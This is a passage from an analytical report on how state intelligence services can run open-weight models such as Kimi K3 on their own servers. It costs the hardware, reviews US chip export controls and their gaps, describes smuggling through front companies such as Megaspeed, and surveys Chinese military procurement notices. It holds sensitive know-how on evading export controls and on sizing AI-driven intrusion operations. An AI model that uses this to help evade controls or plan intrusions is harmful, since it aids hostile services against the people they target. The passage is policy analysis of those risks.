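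Getting Kimi K3 to work well took longer. Umans' first set-up used 16 B200s and could handle only two agents at a time. With four or eight, the cache filled up and the work stopped. The company tried five arrangements in a week and settled on two B300 servers, one for reading input and one for writing output. The pair produced up to 1,163 tokens a second, compared with 907 for a single B300 server.

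Hosting its own model would save a service little money, if any. At SemiAnalysis's rates, a B300 server costs about $430 a day. An intrusion team's twenty daily runs would cost $920 to $1,700 through hosted access, at the $46 to $85 per run that AISI paid. The service would therefore save at most about $460,000 a year, enough to pay only a few engineers. On H200s it would lose money, because SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running Kimi K3 at $4.85 per million tokens, or $9,700 a day for the intrusion team.

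Secrecy is a better reason than cost for an intelligence service to host a model itself. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, makes the same argument about national defence.

### Staff and repairs

One capable engineer can get a large model running. The Hugging Face user used two short scripts and fixed a network setting and a temporary-file conflict between the chips. The user gave up on vLLM, another free program for running models, because it loaded about 130 gigabytes of weights onto each chip instead of 98.

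Keeping the model running takes more people. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed day and night needs at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs $250,000 a year, the five together cost more in a year than two B300 servers. They also need security clearances, and good engineers with clearances are hard to find.

A large model is spread over many chips, so if one of the 16 H200s running Kimi K3 breaks, the whole model stops. Umans treats each linked group of servers as a single point of failure and recommends more than one group. For the intrusion team, this would mean buying a second B300 server, which could handle extra work while the first was running.

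An intelligence service usually cannot return a broken disk to the manufacturer, as a commercial customer can, if the disk has held secret files. A service under sanctions may have no manufacturer to turn to. In either case, the service can keep spare power supplies, network cards and disks, or buy an extra server and take parts from it.

### Updates without an internet connection

On an isolated network, staff have to bring in every update by hand. They download it on another machine, check it for malicious code, copy it to a disk and carry it across. Then they test it on spare hardware before replacing the working version. The service changes the weights only when it wants a new model, but it has to update the software around them frequently.

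The software versions also have to match. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, the program's guide to running the model, requires a recent Nvidia driver and a particular generation of Nvidia's programming tools. According to the guide, two settings can conflict on AMD's chips and "corrupt output without an error". Staff on an isolated network would have to catch such a fault through their own tests.

Delaying updates also reduces speed. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements to free software that grew out of their benchmark in its first months. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) that the best settings for V4-Pro improved almost daily after the model's release. A service that updates twice a year would go months without much of this added speed, though it could compensate with another server or two.

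SGLang does not yet support tool calls for Kimi K3 on Huawei's Ascend cards, according to its guide. An agent relies on tool calls to run commands, so a Chinese service using these cards would have to write that support itself or use different software.

### Running a model on less hardware

A service that is short of memory can store each weight in fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four shrinks GLM-5.2 from 744 to 372 gigabytes, so it fits on half a server. Kimi K3 can't be shrunk as much because Moonshot already publishes it mostly at four bits.

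The loss of quality is hard to estimate. GMI Cloud, which rents out accelerators, claims that four-bit weights make the closely related GLM-5.1 1 to 3 per cent worse on coding tests. But it also says those weights take up about 200 gigabytes, little more than half of what the formula gives, so its figures may be unreliable. SGLang warns that nobody has re-measured Kimi K3's accuracy in any of the set-ups SGLang recommends.

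A small loss of accuracy could matter a lot for an agent. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time and a compressed version 99 per cent. If a task takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the second 13 per cent. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the difference would be smaller. The same loss would hardly matter for sorting messages. A service can measure the loss by running both versions on old cases where it knows the right answer.

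The other option is to keep some of the experts in the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful. This slows the answers down without making them worse. A common connection between ordinary memory and an accelerator carries about 64 gigabytes a second, so fetching the 52 gigabytes that Kimi K3 uses for one token would take about 0.8 seconds.

Zheng and colleagues reduce the delay by keeping some experts on the accelerators and running part of the calculation on the ordinary processors. On decode-heavy reasoning tasks, their system averaged 1.9 to 15.5 times the output speed of the best earlier programs. They tested it on models up to the size of GLM-5.2 and on chips as modest as Nvidia's L4, which has 24 gigabytes of memory.

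The same method can make room for longer texts. With all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight L4s, the cache had space for only 124,000 tokens. Moving some of the experts to ordinary memory raised this to 1.1 million. A service with a handful of weak chips could therefore give a small team a good model, if the team could accept slow responses.

### A few servers or a data centre

A few servers are enough for a headquarters to handle translation, document searches and questions about stolen files. They are also enough for a team that runs a few dozen intrusions a day. Any service with a few million dollars, half a dozen engineers and access to recent chips could run them.

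Working on a national scale takes far more hardware. At 2,000 intrusion runs a day instead of 20, Kimi K3 would need about 570 B300s, which would fill 72 servers, cost about $43 million and draw 1.2 megawatts. Translating a billion messages a day with gpt-oss-120b would take about 870 H200s, with a similar cost and power draw. Either system would be a small data centre with its own cooling and power supply, which is much harder to hide or to build from smuggled parts. A service can avoid needing much of this hardware by filtering messages by sender, place or keyword before passing them to a model.

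Adapting a model to a service's own files falls between these two scales. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters did something similar for legal, tax and news work. At most three dozen engineers and scientists retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Chinese model, on up to 368 B200 GPUs. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for research and experiments that the company can reuse.

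On the company's own tests, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, slightly ahead of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3, which suggests that a service could also remove much of a Chinese model's bias. The coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, so a service that wanted an agent for intrusions would need different training material.

Thomson Reuters needed 46 servers' worth of chips for this, and it started from a model that was already trained. Training a leading model from scratch takes a far larger data centre.

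## What chip controls forbid and how states get chips anyway

An intelligence service can do a lot with five servers containing 40 accelerators in total, but the United States requires a licence to sell such chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rules also apply to foreign sellers, because almost all advanced accelerators depend on American technology. These controls make it hard to buy hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are much less effective at preventing a purchase of 40.

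### What makes a chip controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, judges a chip mainly by how fast it calculates. Its measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bits per number

An H200 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit calculations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main limit at 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also controlled if it fits that performance into a small enough area. Otherwise a buyer could link many small chips to do the work of a large one.

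The United States first restricted accelerator sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower chips for Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

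### Who needs a licence

The strictest rules apply to Macau and to the countries under an American arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

BIS also counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself operates. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker controlled by the Chinese group Geely.

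This ownership test dates from November 2023, but when the government abandoned the Diffusion Rule, exporters began to doubt that the test still applied outside China. A year later, in May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, but let existing data centres keep using the chips they had. In June the bureau added that complete servers were covered too. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips went to Chinese-owned companies abroad while the rule was in doubt. According to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, there is clear evidence that companies tied to China's military industry gained a great deal of computing power from the confusion.

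In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered chips likely to be diverted there. It also restored the requirement for a larger group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan.

| Buyer | What the seller needs |
|---|---|
| Company in China | A licence, which BIS considers case by case for the H200 and normally refuses for faster chips |
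| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | A licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| Anyone in Russia, Iran or North Korea | A licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | A licence, since November 2026 |
| American-owned company in Malaysia | No licence, but the seller must report the sale |
| Chinese-owned company in the United States | No licence |

The last row looks like an oversight. McGuire calls it a loophole and thinks smugglers may have used it.

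### H200s for China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that American companies could sell the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS used to presume it would refuse an application, but it now considers one on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits, and Nvidia's B300 exceeds both.

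The seller also may not ship more than half as much of a product to China as it has sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen its customers. The seller must give BIS a list of remote users who are in, or have parent companies in, Russia, Iran, North Korea or five other places. It must also certify that the sale doesn't break the rules on military users.

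These last conditions are the ones that would stop an intelligence service, and they are probably the weakest. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips after they arrive, so military users would benefit from the sales. This is hard to dispute for a small deployment. The operator of a Chinese data centre with 10,000 H200s could set aside 40 for the Ministry of State Security, and BIS would be unlikely to find out.

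IAPS estimates that the rule allows about 890,000 chips. IFP (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts the maximum at one million, which would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

By the end of May, though, none had arrived. investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) reports that about ten Chinese companies had American clearance to buy H200s, but Beijing, which wants them to buy Chinese chips, had not approved the imports. The companies had ordered more than two million H200s, according to *The H200 Paradox* (2026), a blog post by Introl, which installs data centre equipment.

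### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could legally rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called renting "a path of least resistance" around the chip rules.

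The House of Representatives had passed a bill against the practice in January, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*, but the restriction came from the administration. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence at that point, and one that already had them must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future shipments.

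Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, in one data centre or in several that work as a unit. The White House once equated a TPP of 26.9 million with about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. At that rate, 12 million is about 760 chips of the H200's class, or 95 servers. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000 by Nvidia's published speeds, more than three times the H200's, so the limit is about 220 B300s, or 28 servers.

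The table applies this to the deployments costed earlier. The small one is a headquarters with five servers, which support an intrusion team and 2,000 analysts and process ten million messages a day.

| Deployment | Chips | Combined TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters with five servers | 24 B300s and 16 H200s | 1.5 million | 13% |
| Translating a billion messages a day | 870 H200s | 14 million | 115% |
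| 2,000 intrusion runs a day | 570 B300s | 31 million | 257% |

A Chinese intelligence service could therefore rent all the computing power its headquarters needed without coming near the limit. BIS writes that it wanted to stop the use of computing power at a level suitable for "training or running" advanced models, and it lists cyber-espionage among the dangers. The limit may be sensible for training, but it is far too high to prevent anyone from running a model, since a single B300 server can run Kimi K3.

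Even a larger user could stay under the limit by spreading the work over several unconnected data centres, which is easy for translation because each message can be sent to a different one. The rule also depends on what the supplier knows about its customers, and a spy agency's front company in Dubai would be unlikely to reveal its owner.

The rule is a problem for companies that rent on a much larger scale. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule. The firm expects Chinese AI companies to train more of their models at home and keep running them abroad.

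For an intelligence service, the stronger objection to renting is that the owner of the machines may, with enough effort, be able to read what is on them. Renting therefore suits work on public sources better than work on stolen files.

### Smuggling through intermediaries

Smugglers usually sell to a company that looks acceptable on paper. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

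McGuire describes how Megaspeed got started. In late October 2023, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. About three weeks later, a holding company owned by Megaspeed executive Alice Huang transferred its ownership of Megaspeed to a new Singapore company. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But the Chinese technology company Alibaba had agreed to become its main customer, which helped it borrow billions of dollars. Megaspeed spent the money on AI chips, and the sellers needed no licence because it was officially a Singapore company.

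Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The US government has blacklisted Inspur, but American companies can sell chips to Aivres without a licence because Aivres is in the United States.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang. Senators questioned him on 3 December 2026, and he testified that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smugglers. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for the companies his customers sold to. The senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he did not give a number.

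The Information puts sales to China through this connection at more than $7 billion. At $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would be 175,000 to 280,000 chips.

Estimates of the whole trade vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now believes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, as an H200 does with its surrounding equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million chips. If the figure covers only the chips' own power, there could be twice as many.

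The authorities have intercepted a small part of this. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. It seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, which is less than 1 per cent of the sales that The Information attributes to the Megaspeed connection.

Seizures and estimates both concern smugglers who supply companies, because large orders attract attention. An intelligence service could buy its 40 chips from one of these smugglers or set up its own buyer, as spies have done for decades to get machine tools and radio parts. The chips would fill five servers, which together weigh under a tonne and fit in a van.

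### Old stock and gaming cards

American rules apply to sales, so a chip that reached China or Russia before a rule took effect can keep working there. China's largest stock of such chips is probably the accelerators that Nvidia designed to stay just within the limits. SemiAnalysis counts more than a million that Nvidia shipped legally before BIS tightened the rules again.

One of these, the H20, is more useful to spies than its official rating suggests. It calculates at only about 15 per cent of the H200's speed, which makes it poor for training. But memory speed matters more for running a model, and the H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, against the H200's 4.8. A server with eight of the original H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough for a four-bit version of GLM-5.2. BIS has evidently learned from this, because the January rule limits memory speed as well as TPP.

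Gaming cards offer another way around the rules. The 2023 rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or sold for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 slightly exceeds that limit, so the company made a slower version for China. Ordinary shops outside the embargoed countries sell the faster cards, and a traveller can carry several in a suitcase.

Gaming cards are limited by their memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights take up 60 gigabytes, has to be split across at least three cards, and four would leave some room for the text being processed. That setup is enough for sorting messages. Kimi K3 would need 65 of these cards for its weights alone, and the cards would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. A service with only gaming cards can run a modest model cheaply, but it can't run the best models at a reasonable speed.

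### What Huawei can make

China's own chips give its intelligence services a supply that Washington cannot embargo directly. Introl reports that Huawei planned to ship 600,000 Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, rates a 910C at about 60 per cent of an H100, which has the same computing speed as an H200. Huawei's planned output would therefore equal about 360,000 H200s. The post also cites a CNAS average of several forecasts, 390,000. IFP's comparison implies only about 250,000 for all Chinese manufacturers.

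Each of these figures is small for a country that wants to compete with OpenAI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

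Huawei's output depends on factories that can make its processors. According to the forum post, many people believe that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, made the processors in the 910C, knowingly or not, despite the American ban. McGuire says the November rule restores restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from placing such orders with TSMC or Samsung. Morrison Foerster explains that a factory must presume an advanced chip is a restricted data centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and the rule leaves it fewer ways to do that.

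Chinese factories are trying to make AI chips to replace restricted imports. A second brief from FDD (2026) reports that the manufacturer Hua Hong may take over some production of Huawei's AI chips from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The Commerce Department has moved to stop American suppliers from equipping some of Hua Hong's plants.

Memory may be a tighter limit. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and the United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, China's main producer, could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. If so, Huawei would need stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory to reach 600,000.

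Slow memory also holds back the finished chips. Huawei said in 2025 that the first version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 950, would have 128 gigabytes of memory, nearly as much as an H200, but would read it only a third as fast. The company promised a second version with faster memory for late 2026. According to a forecast in the forum post, no Huawei chip will come close to the H200 overall before the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027.

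Ascend chips are already good enough for running models. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it published the software it uses for this, according to TechNode. A Chinese intelligence service can now download weights and software that a large company has tested with real customers. This removes much of the engineering work that used to make Nvidia chips more attractive. However, V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller models, and a service that prefers Kimi K3 would still have to deal with the lack of support for agents on Ascend.

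SGLang lists 32 Ascend cards as enough to run Kimi K3. Huawei's planned output for 2026 would be enough for nearly 19,000 such setups. The Chinese state can supply its own intelligence services first, so a chip shortage in China affects companies rather than those services.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has no equivalent of Huawei, but it had bought many American accelerators before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, had three supercomputers on the November 2021 TOP500 list, with more than 3,700 Nvidia A100s between them. A server with eight of the 80-gigabyte version has 640 gigabytes of memory, so three such servers can hold Kimi K3. The A100 is slow by current standards, and after five years some will have failed, but a Russian intelligence service could presumably claim a few dozen that still work.

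Russia has also imported newer chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server holds eight accelerators, so the shipment may have contained nearly 9,000. Dell sells the server with several kinds of accelerator, and trade records do not show for certain which kind these had. Even if only one in a hundred of the servers had H100s, Russia would have received enough for a small deployment.

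Far less is known about Iran and North Korea, and it is uncertain whether their services own enough recent accelerators to run a leading model. Neither country has a publicly documented cluster on the scale of Yandex's, and American sanctions make almost any direct sale to them illegal, even of chips well below the TPP limit.

Iran and North Korea could still run a small deployment. Even North Korea can afford five servers. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in February 2025, several hundred times the servers' price. Both countries have long bought restricted goods through companies in China and the Gulf. A dealer who can get thousands of chips to Shenzhen should be able to send 40 to Tehran or Pyongyang.

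They might also use machines in China remotely. The January rule requires sellers of H200s to list their buyers' remote users from Russia, Iran and North Korea, so BIS clearly considers this a risk. That requirement doesn't apply to Huawei's chips, which a Chinese data centre can rent to anyone the Chinese government permits. An Iranian service that rented them would depend on the data centre's owner and the Chinese government instead of on Anthropic and the US government.

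The evidence for a small deployment is therefore strong for China and good for Russia. For Iran and North Korea, it rests mainly on how easily others have obtained similar hardware.

### Whether limiting scale is enough

Export controls appear to restrict how much a service can do with AI more than whether it can use AI at all. A small deployment needs so few chips that even very good enforcement would let enough through to supply one. If the authorities stopped 99 per cent of a smuggling trade of 140,000 chips a year, 1,400 would still arrive, enough to equip 35 headquarters with 40 chips each.

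Supporters of the controls can reply that large-scale use matters most, so forcing a hostile service to choose its targets is a considerable success. An intrusion team limited to 20 runs a day has to make that choice, while one with 2,000 can try every supplier to every defence ministry in Europe and find the ones it can break into. Similarly, a service that can translate every call may find people it had never heard of, whom it will miss if it can translate only the calls of people it already suspects.

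The controls also affect services indirectly, through the models they download. If a shortage of accelerators delays the next model from Moonshot or DeepSeek by six months, a Russian service that relies on those companies' weights also waits six months, even if it has all the chips it wants. This may be the most important effect of the controls on services outside China.

How well the reply holds depends on the country. Suppose China's services wanted to make 2,000 intrusion runs a day with Kimi K3. The B300s needed equal about 2,000 H200s by TPP, but the job could take as many as 33,000 H200s if performance were as poor as SemiAnalysis measured with untuned software. That is 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026, if CNAS's average is right. China's AI companies would notice the loss of 8.5 per cent, but the state could insist on it.

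Russia is closer to the limit. Nearly 9,000 H100s would be more than enough to translate a billion messages a day with a small model. They might be enough for 2,000 daily runs with Kimi K3, depending on how well Russian engineers tuned the software, but Russian companies want accelerators too. Iran and North Korea would probably struggle to collect even the 870 chips needed for the translation, and buying that many would make their suppliers much easier to notice. So the controls probably limit large-scale use most in the countries with the fewest alternatives, and least in China, their main target.

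### Bills in Congress and location checks

McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026 that would strengthen the controls, including the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which are both mainly about scale.

The AI Overwatch Act would write into law the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, to China. McGuire says the ban would last at least 18 months. The version a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 had a two-year ban, according to Introl, and would have let Congress veto future licences. If the act became law, a president could no longer allow these sales by changing a regulation, as Trump did with the H200.

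The MATCH Act would ban all exports to China of immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which print circuits on chips by shining deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Chinese chip factories rely on these machines because they cannot buy ASML's more advanced ones. The factories could keep using the machines they already own, so the ban would limit Huawei's growth over several years but hardly affect the chips an intelligence service could get next month.

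The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses in May 2025, bears more directly on small deployments. It would require exported accelerators to have a way to check their location and sellers to report chips found in the wrong place.

The usual proposal relies on the time a signal takes. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip replies with an answer signed by a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and this one has to go there and back, so:

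greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away, so it could be in Malaysia but not in China. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a response but cannot speed it up, so a fast response proves that the chip is near the server. Network congestion also causes delays, so a slow response does not prove that the chip has left the country.

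Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that can estimate a chip's location in this way. If every buyer in Malaysia had to use it, BIS could learn within days that a shipment had gone missing. In the Megaspeed case, investigators were still trying to count the chips years after the sales began.

An intelligence service would keep its servers on an isolated network, where they could not respond to outside queries. BIS could use the lack of response to identify which dealer to investigate, and that dealer might lose its supply, but the service would still have working chips. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new permission, and it has publicly rejected building any kind of kill switch. Foreign customers would also be reluctant to buy chips that Washington could turn off. Such a design would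 not affect the H20s and H100s already in China and Russia.

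## What is known of services already using open-weight models

Chinese military researchers have adapted open-weight models for intelligence work, and Chinese military bodies have asked suppliers for models that run on isolated networks. Hackers with suspected ties to the Chinese and Russian states have used open-weight models in real attacks. But there is very little public evidence of an intelligence service running such a model on its own machines, and the clearest example comes from Mali.

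The evidence varies in strength. A patent or research paper shows somebody worked on an idea, and a purchase notice shows a military body wanted something, though not that it arrived. A contractor's claim may be advertising. An observed operation is better evidence of use, but even a well-documented one may not reveal which model the attackers used, whose machines it ran on or who employed them.

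### Patents and research papers

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American security company Recorded Future, examines the Chinese military's interest in language models for intelligence work. It draws on military newspapers, academic papers, patent applications, purchase records and contractors' publications. It concludes that the military and Chinese arms companies have "very likely" adapted both foreign and Chinese models for this purpose. Haver did not test the technical claims in these sources, and warns that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate.

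Researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities described one of the adapted models in a June 2024 paper. They took Llama 13B, a small model from the American company Meta, and trained it further to analyse public sources. They said it could help with intelligence analysis, strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

Retraining a Llama model normally requires a copy of the weights, so the researchers probably did not depend on a provider. Thirteen billion weights take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a single accelerator. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid military use and espionage, but Meta cannot stop anyone who already has the weights from using them for those purposes.

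The paper is much weaker evidence that an intelligence service uses the model. Its authors worked at research institutes and wrote that current language models made up too much to be used directly on public sources.

The Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state-owned arms maker Norinco, patented a more ambitious design. The academy applied for the patent in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. The system builds on ChatGLM, a family of open-weight models by the Beijing company Zhipu and Tsinghua University.

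The developers first collect public information, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. They sort this material into nine datasets, including one of intelligence reports and one of tactical guidelines. Military specialists then check a set of sample instructions and answers, which the developers use to retrain the model. They adjust only a small part of the weights, which takes far less computing power than retraining all of them. A separate store holds the latest intelligence, and the software adds material from it to each prompt, so the developers don't have to retrain the model whenever new intelligence arrives.

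A service could hardly put its agents' reports into such a system unless the model ran on a network the service controlled. The patent therefore implies local deployment, but it doesn't show that anyone built the system or used it on real reports.

Other military patents are even harder to interpret. One from the Academy of Military Sciences describes a model that turns English-language websites into Chinese news briefs, and mentions Llama, Qwen, ChatGLM and several others. Another describes software for summarising intelligence and mentions closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Patent applicants often list alternatives so that the patent covers as much as possible, so naming a model is weak evidence that the applicant used it. The National University of Defense Technology put OpenAI's logo in its diagrams for a satellite imagery system, but Haver could not tell whether the system used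 any OpenAI tool.

Reuters later reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and purchase records. It found that military institutions were still using Nvidia chips and that 35 patent filings mentioned the A100, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. The filings suggest that researchers with access to Chinese chips still found old American ones useful, but they do not prove smuggling, because the A100 came out in 2020, two years before the United States restricted its sale to China.

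Some of the performance claims in this literature are hard to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system analysed 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds. That is less than five milliseconds per scenario, so either the system processed a great many scenarios at once or ordinary simulation software did most of the analysis.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

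Purchase notices are more informative than patents because the buyer has set aside money, or at least begun to. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, identifies dozens of notices from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts.

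The PLA's purchasing site publishes around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so these were perhaps one in every 50,000 to 100,000. The number is a poor measure of how widely the military uses DeepSeek, since one contract can supply a whole headquarters and the most secret purchases presumably never appear on a public site.

One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company from the coal-mining province of Shanxi. It is eligible for classified work, and its machines mainly use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend accelerators. Cheung and Lau write that much of its revenue appears to come from defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. The low end of that range, 20 million yuan, is about $3 million, slightly more than the five-server headquarters described earlier would cost. An order of this size would use very little of Huawei's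 output.

These contracts show that the Chinese military buys enough domestic hardware to run good models. They do not show which models run on it or whether the users are intelligence staff.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found notices that specify where the models should run. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of these notices.

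- In October 2024 a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them for local use.
- In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that would support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May 2026 a request for comments called for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and models from the Chinese company MiniMax to work entirely without internet access. The buyer wanted to use them to write software and build agents.
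- In July 2026 a notice named DeepSeek for a cyber range, where military staff practise on simulated networks. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The May request is the best evidence that the Chinese military wants to run several open-weight models beyond the reach of any provider. The request for four model families suggests that the buyer did not want to depend on one publisher. The cyber range notice is closest to an intelligence service's work, since a team that practises intrusions with DeepSeek can presumably use it in real ones. But the committees cite no real attack that Chinese forces carried out with DeepSeek's help.

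In another notice from July 2026, the PLA asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help doctors with medical records. It buys these models for ordinary office work too, so a notice that mentions DeepSeek is not necessarily about spying.

### Doubts inside the Chinese military

Chinese military researchers have also published reasons for caution. In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences warned that a ChatGPT-like model's weaknesses in intelligence could have catastrophic consequences if it were part of a command system. Other researchers at the academy complained that they lacked suitable training material, partly because state secrets are difficult to use. They also worried that rivals would use AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts.

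Running a model locally solves only some of these problems. It makes training on secret files safer because the files stay on the service's network. But a local model can produce false information as easily as a hosted one, and a forged document can lead to wrong answers from either.

Cheung and Lau found similar disagreements about DeepSeek. Writers at an army academy thought its R1 model was too large for small vehicles in the field. They considered V3 more compact, but complained that it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others feared that open-source components could expose code or leak data.

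DeepSeek's R1 and V3 both have 671 billion weights, so V3 is no easier to fit on a small vehicle. An article in favour of DeepSeek claimed that it could run on drones because it was one-eighth the size of GPT-4. But at eight bits per weight, the full model needs 671 gigabytes of memory, which means a server with eight large accelerators. The article may have meant DeepSeek's much smaller models, but those are also much less capable.

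Most of these worries concern battlefield decisions, where a mistake can kill people within minutes. A bad summary of a foreign newspaper does less harm, and an analyst can check it against the original, so the worries are probably a smaller obstacle to the reading that makes up most intelligence work. Cheung and Lau report that the police use DeepSeek mostly to draft documents, which suggests that the police are also starting with simple tasks.

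### A contractor's claim and visits to Zhipu

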